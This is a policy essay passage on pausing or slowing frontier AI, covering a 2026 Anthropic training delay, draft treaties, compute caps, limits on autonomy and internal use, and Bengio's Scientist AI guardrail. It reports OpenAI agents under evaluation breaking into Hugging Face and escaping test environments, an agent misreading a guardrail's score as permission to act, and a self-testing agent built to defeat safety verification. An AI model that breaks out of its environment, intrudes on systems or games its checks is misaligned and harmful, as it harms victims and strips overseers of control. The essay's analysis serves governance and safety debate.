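Anthropic tried something close to a unilateral pause in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It said no safety incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that it would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. It also paused general release of new frontier models.

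Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" in such a close race. But by the formula, a pause that long delays the frontier by six weeks at most, and not at all if a rival is already as advanced. Freedom Bunker points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

However, the formula leaves out what the company does with the time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work over several months, that more than 100 others would follow, and that small-scale research continued. This work may make Anthropic's own models safer even if the frontier arrives on the same day. The delay is also some evidence against the claim that a leading company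 cannot wait, though only for a wait of weeks.

### A long halt by treaty

When several developers pause together, the first formula still applies, with *g* as the distance to the nearest developer outside the group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, they think somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want a halt that could last decades, so they conclude that it must cover the whole world.

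Their draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which other powerful states could join. The rules for training new models depend on how many computing operations the training uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
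| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | Unrestricted |

People could go on using existing AI, but the upper limit on computing is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

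Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on leading developers needing thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies would locate the existing chips, inspectors would check how they were used, and members could impose sanctions on states that refused to join. The agreement would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, because better methods could otherwise make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

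In 2023, Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a long halt because he thought people had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and would have very little time to find out once it existed. He also supported short voluntary pauses. He thought that if the current leaders in AI stopped, they might gain years in which governments could set up a lasting halt, and that even a few months could be decisive if governments used them well.

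Bensinger rejected the usual objection that if careful developers pause, careless ones will take the lead. He did not think the future looked any brighter if the most responsible company built smarter-than-human AI first, because he did not expect that company to know how to use it safely either. Much of the dispute about unilateral pauses depends on whether a careful leader could make the technology safe. If it could, the world loses something valuable when that leader falls behind. If nobody could, stopping sacrifices nothing of value to the world, and any delay is a gain.

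Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued against an indefinite pause in the same year. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end. A pause meant to be short could turn into a long one, as happened in Germany after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when a three-month moratorium became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering, but Barnett expected people to keep extending an AI pause because nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions.

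Barnett objected mainly to the enforcement. A country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, and governments cannot even stop each other from offering low taxes to attract foreign money. Barnett thought that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. On this view, governments could prevent deployment only through measures that Barnett thought too harmful to justify on the evidence then available, which is not quite the same as deployment being collectively forced.

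The comparison with tax havens is weaker than it looks, because a country can become a tax haven just by passing a law, whereas an AI developer needs chips, which others can count. But counting chips may become less effective as training needs less computing. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months. If the same held for language models, training that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fit under the draft's upper limit in about five years. Barnett also thought that 10<sup>24</sup> operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. A lasting halt would therefore need lower and lower limits or effective controls on research, which intrude much further into people's lives than controls on chips do.

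Barnett also thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality quite well. That was a fair description of the evidence in 2023. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives governments more concrete evidence, though it was very far from a catastrophe.

### Hurry first, then wait briefly

A pause can also come too early to be useful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for many scenarios. Developers would move quickly until they have a system as capable as people in all areas, then wait briefly before fully deploying it.

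Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left to live on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, a launch today increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Compared with never launching, almost any gamble then looks worthwhile. The more useful comparison is with launching later, when the system may be safer but some people will have died waiting.

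Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can finally study the real thing. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for around a year, and then slower progress as the easier problems run out. Suppose the risk at the start of the wait is 20%, falls to 10% in the first year and to 9% in the second, and that 2.5% of people die of other causes each year. The chance that a person alive at the start survives to enjoy a successful launch is then:

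| Wait before launch | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| One year | 87.8% |
| Two years | 86.5% |

A year's wait is best here because the second year reduces the risk by less than it costs in ordinary deaths.

These conclusions depend on whose interests count. Someone who also cares about the many people who might live in the future would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in risk, as Bostrom showed in earlier work. The 1,400 years are also an assumption, and if superintelligence added much less to people's lives, they would have less reason to hurry.

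Competition makes Bostrom's plan harder to follow. The system is most profitable just when the developer is supposed to wait. A developer with a three-month lead could use that time for the early weeks of rapid safety progress, but it couldn't wait through the following year unless its rivals agreed to wait too. By rushing to reach the pause, the developer might also make its rivals rush, which would shorten its lead. And "full deployment" would have to include internal use, or the company could use the system to build a stronger one while it waited.

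Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to secret military projects. If the pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If companies kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI capabilities could jump when it ended. This last danger is greatest when everyone knows the end date, because companies can build data centres and prepare training data in advance. They have less reason to do this if the pause ends only when developers can show that a system is safe, but Barnett expected that a pause of this kind would never end.

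### Promises with conditions

A conditional commitment avoids fixing the length of a pause in advance. In another version of Bostrom's model, a developer tests its system repeatedly, launches soon if the results are good, and otherwise keeps working. The tests are crude, so they can catch a terrible system but would let through many that are still very dangerous. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test four times out of five, and one with a 20% chance fails once in five. If the risk stayed the same throughout, the first system would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, and the second would do so about half the time.

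Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge act on the results. Individual forcing makes a single company's promise to pause hardest to keep when the results call for a pause, because the model that triggers the promise is probably also the most valuable one the company has ever built. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any model had triggered it.

A company can deal with this by promising to stop when all the other leading developers have bound themselves to stop too. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer that makes this promise gets 3 if its rival makes it too. If the rival refuses, both race and each gets 1, the same as the developer would have got without the promise. So the promise never leaves the developer worse off, even in this game, where trust alone doesn't help.

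The promise must bind once everyone has made it, and each side must be able to tell whether the others have stopped. The greater the danger a developer sees, the less sure it needs to be. Bensinger thought that a detailed statement from a company like Google DeepMind could easily make him 75% confident that it had stopped, but that reaching 95% would be hard. In the stag hunt described earlier, 75% was enough for a developer that put the risk of disaster at 15%, but not for one that put it at 11%.

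Such a promise also gives every party a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some of them have not. Developers could require fewer signatures, but then they would have to accept some competition from those who stayed out.

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Amodei defined pacing as building AI slowly enough for companies to align and safeguard their models and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Training and technical progress would continue. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

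Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now considers current models extremely informative, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants the time used to run the companies more reliably, work out what happens inside models, and test them for longer. He wants the public to have time to debate how to use AI, too.

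Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the threat from authoritarian states. He was blunter about feasibility in an interview, saying that foreign adversaries would build the technology anyway and that trillions of dollars of capital worked against even slight restraint.

These obstacles also apply to pacing. A law that slows every American company has to overcome opposition from the same investors, and an agreement with China needs similar inspections whether the parties stop or slow down. Pacing is easier because it requires less sacrifice and gives cheats less to gain, but the difference is one of degree. If governments could enforce a real slowdown, "infeasible" would be too strong a word for a pause, and Amodei would have to rely more on the claim that a pause is undesirable.

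The American lead also seems too short to give Amodei the time he wants. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and slow to half speed for two years, which gives them an extra year. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, they would end up three months ahead. If export controls on chips held them to three quarters of that speed, the Americans would keep a three-month lead. Amodei's plan therefore needs either China's cooperation or strong export controls, and he proposes both. But the controls, which make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, also give China a reason not to cooperate.

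His most specific proposal, from November, is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. If a company could work *m* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days delays its work by *w* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

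| Speed of research with the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 | 25 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 38 |
| 10 times as fast | 13 | 68 |

The limit would slow developers most when AI speeds up research most, which is when people have the least time to react. It would slow them much less at present. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would without it. Each new model probably adds less speedup than that, so Anthropic's own rule may delay it by only a few days per generation. Companies could also avoid a legal limit by making several modest improvements instead of one large one, unless the law counted them together.

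AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could limit risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company could meet this limit every month and still run a risk of about 11% over a year. The group admits that such a system would need more preparation and be difficult to run well. Nobody can yet measure existential risk to within a percentage point, so the assessors would have to rely heavily on judgement.

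### The attempt to coordinate in 2026

In 2026 many of the people building AI publicly asked for help slowing down. Anthropic was the first, calling in June for a global mechanism that could slow or pause development. Scientific American reports that the company offered few details, but loosely based the idea on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles and said that developers would have to prove they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

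According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

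Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The signatories were making the argument from individual forcing, and accordingly concluded that governments should make a collective stop possible, since nobody could stop alone.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who head three rival developers, supported him. The US and Chinese governments both refused. Alberto reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China's reaction was unsurprising, since Amodei was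 asking it to slow down while the United States kept restricting its supply of chips. Amodei notes that the two governments did cooperate on a smaller measure when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord commits developers of frontier models to four layers of control:

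- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord did not slow anyone down, and it sets no limit on training, release or the use of AI to build AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Outside auditors could eventually help verify a slowdown,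 so the accord may be useful preparation for one if companies give the auditors enough access.

Amodei's proposals at the end of November went further. Mynavi News sets out the five principles he wants Congress to follow:

- companies assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release
- government agencies or approved outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk
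- independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees
- a much stronger model has to wait before it helps to build the next one
- models at each level of capability have to meet matching safety standards, and the authorities can block those that don't

The last of these resembles the promise Anthropic abandoned in February, but the government would enforce it on every frontier developer. A company that gave up the promise because rivals might not match it can support such a law without contradicting itself.

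Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thought slowing down was not enough and wanted Congress to pass a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed, which would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected in Freedom Bunker that the plan depends entirely on a trustworthy regulator and lets the leading companies write the rules. A leading company does have something to gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, but a rule can be good for both Anthropic and the public.

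The episode is an incomplete test of collective forcing. The two most important governments declined to try for an agreement on pace, so there was none that could collapse because a member cheated or an outsider overtook the group. Their refusal makes a coordinated pause less likely in the near future, but it does not show that one would fail. The companies also gave up little by backing a slowdown that had not begun.

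The only binding restrictions in this episode came from governments, before the accord. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because GPT-5.6 had shown similar capabilities. The AI Futures Project had claimed that the American government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, and a reader objected that no law allows this. The two cases show that officials could temporarily hold back particular models made by two of the strongest competitors, but they do not settle whether officials could impose a general slowdown.

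## What the argument implies for limits on capability

A capability restriction limits what AI systems may be able to do, or the training, tasks or access that would make them able to do it. Unlike a pause, which stops development for a time, it can stay in force while other development continues. The refusal position is a capability restriction because it rules out only systems whose work people cannot check. How much competition threatens a restriction depends on how many people have to comply, what they would gain by cheating, and whether anyone would notice.

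| What the limit covers | Who must comply | What a breach would earn | How others would see it | What people must still supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chipmakers, data centres and large developers | A more capable system, perhaps years early | Chip records and metering | Every system under the cap |
| Autonomy and generality | Developers, and anyone who can build software around a model | Faster work with fewer staff | Tests of the model, which miss what users add later | The advice that people act on |
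| Tasks | Every organisation that uses AI | The cost of the staff or checks it drops | Inspections of how each organisation works | The permitted tasks, which people can judge |
| Access to finished models | Developers | Sales, or private use of a stronger model than rivals have | Easily for a public release, hardly at all for internal use | The work of everyone with access |

### Computing power

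In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute calls on governments to cap the training of any model at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the speed of any system at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The training cap limits how capable a system can become, and the speed cap limits how fast it can work. About 100,000 H100 chips, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, would reach the speed cap, and would reach the training cap after running for about 116 days. No model had used that much training by March 2025, so the training cap would not have restricted the systems of the time. It is 1,000 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

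Each model's total includes all the computing that contributed to it. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the computing used to train the large one. A developer therefore couldn't make an illegal model legal by copying its abilities into a smaller one.

Only a few companies would have to change what they do. ASML makes all the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC makes most of the chips, and a handful of firms such as Nvidia design them. Aguirre wants AI chips to have controls like those that lock a stolen phone. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, and chips in large clusters would stop working unless a remote authority kept renewing their permission. The authority could also check where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message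 within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. The authority would learn how much computing the owner had used without seeing the data or the model.

The United States would begin by asking companies to stop any training above the cap while it negotiated with China and others, and it could easily lift the limit if those countries refused to follow. But the controls would not constrain a country that stayed out of the agreement and made its own chips.

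Better training methods would weaken this cap, just as they would the draft treaty's. Aguirre cites about the same rate for image recognition as Barnett did, a 2.5-fold fall each year in the computing needed for a given performance. At that rate, systems now far above the cap would eventually fit under it:

| Computing a system needs today | When it would fit under the cap |
|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | In 2.5 years |
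| 100 times the cap | In 5 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | In 7.5 years |

By the same figures, a developer that secretly used ten times the permitted computing power would have a system that its law-abiding rivals could not match for, very roughly, two and a half years, which is a very large lead in a close race.

Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the cap as methods improved. If they improved at the rate seen in image recognition, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within five years to hold capability steady. The EU's AI Act already uses that threshold, though only to give developers extra duties. inno3 counts about a dozen suppliers worldwide whose models exceed it. So a cap that restrained nobody in early 2025 would come to forbid training runs as large as those that about a dozen companies had already completed. Governments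 would probably find each reduction harder to agree on than the original cap.

Hardware is getting cheaper too, by about 30% a year for the same performance. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.7 million in five years. The authority would then have to watch much smaller clusters, with many more owners.

A computing cap is also a poor guide to whether people can check a system's work. Aguirre describes computing as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms human experts at its task but used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Aguirre accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent general systems powerful enough to disrupt society. Under a higher cap, people would still need a way to supervise those systems or a separate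 rule against using them.

### Autonomy and generality

Aguirre would therefore add rules based on three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps without much human oversight, strong in generality if it can do many kinds of work it wasn't specifically trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches experts at what it does best. AlphaFold has only the last of these, and GPT-4 had only generality. The rules tighten as a system combines more of them:

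| The system is strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| Two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

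A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Any system above the computing caps would be illegal, whatever its properties.

Since regulation takes years to write, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for harm their systems caused, even if nobody could prove the developers had been careless. Systems that clearly lacked one property would stay under the ordinary rules, which usually require a victim to prove fault.

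Making companies pay for harm without proof of fault could change which product they prefer. Suppose an autonomous agent would earn a company $10 million a year and a passive version, which only gives advice, would earn $6 million. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. If victims could prove fault one time in ten, the company would expect to pay $0.5 million a year and would choose the agent. If it always had to pay, it would expect to pay $5 million a year and would choose the passive version. However, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability deters the largest disasters least. Aguirre worries instead that lawsuits take years and would probably end in fines too small to matter to such rich companies, so he also wants executives to be personally liable for gross negligence. If liability still didn't deter a company, a judge could halt a project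 that clearly endangered the public.

People have long disputed whether many companies would accept the passive version. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. People came to call such a system a tool AI, as opposed to an agent AI, which carries out the plan itself.

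The essayist Gwern replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would win in the market for two reasons. The first is that people want things done, and advice is only a substitute. The second is that the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better AI needs only one minute, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast.

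Chess players who teamed up with computers at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games by adding their own mistakes. A person who approves an AI's decisions may likewise do more harm than good once the AI is much better at the task.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to look at next. Suppose someone has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is above various values. To be sure of finding it, they need ten questions if they can choose each one after hearing the last answer, but 999 if they have to choose them all in advance. An AI that picks its own experiments has a similar advantage over one that learns from a fixed set of data.

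This forecast has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to a book warning about superintelligence, observes that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. When Bengio founded a nonprofit to build an alternative in June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* noted that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees.

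The argument is about what buyers choose when the law lets them. Gwern says that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure will always be there. The essay therefore supports the claims that companies will probably deploy agents and that a company that abstained alone would lose business, but it does not show that a law covering every company would fail.

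Gwern and Aguirre also disagree about how much people would lose if AI's autonomy were limited. Aguirre thinks the loss would be surprisingly small, because doctors and physicists with powerful tools could do most of what an AI doctor or physicist would do, though he concedes that some cures would arrive later. A company that broke the limit would gain little if he is right, but a great deal if Gwern is right that tools would also be less intelligent. In that case, the authorities would need much better ways to catch it.

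### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, thinks we don't have to choose between weak tools and dangerous agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People could use it for research, for help building smarter AI safely, or as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions.

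This partly answers Gwern's point about learning. A system that can predict the results of experiments can also estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a person can carry it out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific discovery does not need agents trained by trial and error. However, a company would still lose time while it waits for the person.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the proposal a mathematical form and describes two main differences from ordinary training. First, developers would label most text as something that somebody said, so that the system learns to explain people's claims and goals without adopting them. For example, it would learn from "a company said its drug is safe" and estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Second, developers would never reward the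 system for what happens after it gives an answer, so no training signal would favour answers that steer people towards some outcome.

The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. Take all the possible predictors that fit the training target equally well, and let *R* be the largest share of them, at any level of fit, that would be dangerous. Let *C* be the most that training could multiply this share by accident. Then

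chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one predictor in a million were dangerous (*R*) and training could raise that share up to a hundredfold (*C*), the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours such answers. These are arguments about plausibility, and nobody has measured either number for a real system.

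The result is also narrower than the word "safe" implies, because it excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors. The paper sets requirements for labelling the text but provides no finished method for doing it. Most importantly here, it says the guarantees do not prevent anyone from making the predictor part of an agent.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, explains that separate code, which people could audit, would handle any actions. The guardrail would compare the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it does nothing. Suppose that doing nothing carries a 0.1% chance of some harm and a proposed action carries a 1% chance. The action would make the harm ten times as likely, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would block it.

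A guardrail like this could make agents acceptable to more buyers, so it is closer to a method of supervision than to a limit on autonomy. It would also be expensive. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors and would need resources on the scale of the leading AI systems. LawZero started with $30 million. A company that paid for a second system of that size would be at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't, unless the law required every company to have one.

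Agents can also mistake a guardrail's low risk score for permission to act. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a deleted video. A separate guardrail system predicted no risk from the agent's next step, and the agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead. This is a single case, and the guardrail was not a Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls for the whole system.

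Any test for dangerous agents also has a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the test on itself, then does something unsafe if the test labels it safe and something harmless if the test labels it unsafe.

The theorem rules out a perfect test, but regulators may not need one. They could approve only agents that they can prove safe. They would then reject some safe agents, as a cautious drug regulator rejects some safe drugs, but they would not approve any unsafe ones. A strict limit on autonomy must therefore exclude some harmless products, which a rival outside the rules could sell.

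Bengio does not expect a safer design to win the market by itself. In a November 2026 interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he also calls on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

### Tasks or training

Krueger proposed in 2023 that developers align AI systems only on tasks people can judge, which limits what people ask AI to do. Of the four kinds of restriction, this one is closest to the refusal position because it depends directly on whether people can check the work.

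It is also the hardest to enforce, because every organisation that uses AI would have to comply. A bank could breach it by letting an AI assistant's recommendations through without anyone thinking about them, and its records would still show that a person had approved them. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the online version of a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes how this could happen gradually. A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers gets one too, its advice is repeatedly good, and eventually the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead".

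Some laws already limit the tasks AI may be used for. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and provides for human oversight of others, such as employment and healthcare. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty of oversight, because an inspector can detect a social scoring scheme more easily than a manager who has stopped reading the AI's output.

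In the replies to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, the commenter who thought a system clever enough to run a company would be dangerous in any job also argued that the situation would be unstable even if developers only trained larger language models to predict text. A little further training by anyone, or a small quirk in a model's behaviour, could cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought it more reasonable to ask developers not to train such systems than to ask people to avoid complicated uses of them afterwards.

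The commenter added that if such systems existed anyway, people would probably want well-aligned AI doing complicated work to help them survive. A norm against aligning AI on complicated tasks would then be harmful. This is a serious problem with relying only on a limit on tasks, because people who respected the limit would have weaker tools than those who ignored it.

Krueger's answer that the two limits are compatible is convincing but incomplete. A limit on training makes violations of the limit on tasks less dangerous, because no available system is competent enough to do the worst damage. A limit on tasks covers systems that the training limit still allows but whose work people can't judge in some areas.

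But Krueger recognised that both limits depend on people being worried enough and well enough coordinated, so success on one would usually mean success on the other. Having both therefore gives less protection than it appears to. If each limit had a 50% chance of holding, both would fail 25% of the time if their chances were independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeeded or failed together. In the latter case, the second limit would add no protection.

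Krueger also disagreed with the commenter about training, which he thought mattered as well as capability. He thought that without reinforcement learning and similar methods that seem designed to produce agents, developers probably wouldn't get agents for a long time, if ever.

Another reader objected that an agent is easy to build once somebody has a perfect oracle, a system that only answers questions. A programmer connects the oracle to software that can act in the world, asks it which action would best achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The combined system pursues a goal even though the oracle has none. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the oracle might recommend this arrangement itself. If someone asks for the best plan that uses all their resources, those resources include a very capable AI, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

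Krueger replied that he had meant to include such engineering among the methods to avoid, and accepted that somebody else would then build the agent. So a developer can keep a promise to sell only oracles without stopping agents from being used. This is individual forcing in the sense that one company's abstention doesn't prevent the outcome. The same is true even if every developer of large models abstains, because their customers can build the loop.

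How much this matters depends on who controls the oracle. If the developer runs it on its own computers, it can watch for the repeated pattern of questions and cut off the customer. Aguirre suggests designing oracles to avoid answering questions about what to do, though he admits that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. If customers can download the oracle, they can remove that restriction and nobody can cut them off. Limiting an oracle's autonomy therefore also requires limiting access to it.

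### Access to finished models

Limits on access are easy to apply to public releases. Few developers make the strongest models, anyone can see when one goes on sale, and companies have already restricted some models to approved customers. A developer that breaks such a limit gains sales but is almost certain to be caught.

Internal use is much harder to limit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an incident that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a rule that took effect only on release would not have covered it.

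Developers can also gain a lot from a model before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. In a race to automate AI research, a company might prefer to keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. A limit on release would then do the company little harm and might even give it more reason for secrecy. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build its successor is one of the few limits aimed at this kind of use.

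European law shows how hard the boundary is to draw. Apollo Research notes that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo reads this exemption as ending with any deployment, even an internal one, but finds it unclear how this applies to general-purpose models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A European Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

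On that reading, the law applies to an internal model only after something has gone wrong. The Commission may test a broader reading. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December 2026. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

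Outsiders would also need to find out when a company breached a limit on internal use. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was the victim, but nobody outside a company would notice an internal model taking over work that staff could no longer check. The investigators who examined the OpenAI agents spent six days on the company's premises, with its permission. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. A limit on internal use therefore depends on inspectors with a right to enter, as a limit on training does. But these inspectors would have to understand how people at the company work, as well as count chips.

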